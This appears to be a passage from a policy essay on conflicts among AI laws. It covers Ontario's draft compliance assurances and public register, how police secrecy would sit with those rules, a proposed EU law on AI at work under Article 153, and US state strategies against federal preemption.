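The Law Commission of Ontario drafted replacement text for several sections of the Act. Its most useful provision for conflicts would require a public body to give an "assurance regarding compliance with other relevant legal obligations" before using an AI system. Someone in the police force would then have to look up the thirty-day rule before the system created its first log. The draft puts impact assessments on a public register, but not these assurances. If the assurances were added, and each body listed any duties it had dropped, the register would also record overrides.

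The draft register entry describes the tool, its audits and its training data. A police force could supply all of that without revealing an operation, though police would object that a public register warns criminals. The Commission's separate duty to notify each person affected by an AI-assisted decision is harder to reconcile with covert work, but the police powers would prevail over that duty because the draft does not change section 14.

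Besides a sectoral approach, Hacker and colleagues recommended a separate EU law on AI at work, under Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. This law could restore the duty to tell factory workers about an AI system, a duty that no longer covers machinery. It would take years to negotiate, but Article 153 lets member states keep stricter worker protections, so a weak EU law would not lower stronger national standards.

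American state legislators worry that Congress will preempt their AI laws. Wu (2025), in *Craft Congress-Proof AI Law, State Senator Says*, reports that Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, urged colleagues in July 2025 to write laws that can withstand this. A paramountcy clause has no force against a federal statute, but a state can put some duties into general laws on negligence, fraud or discrimination that never mention AI. Most preemption proposals so far have spared such laws.
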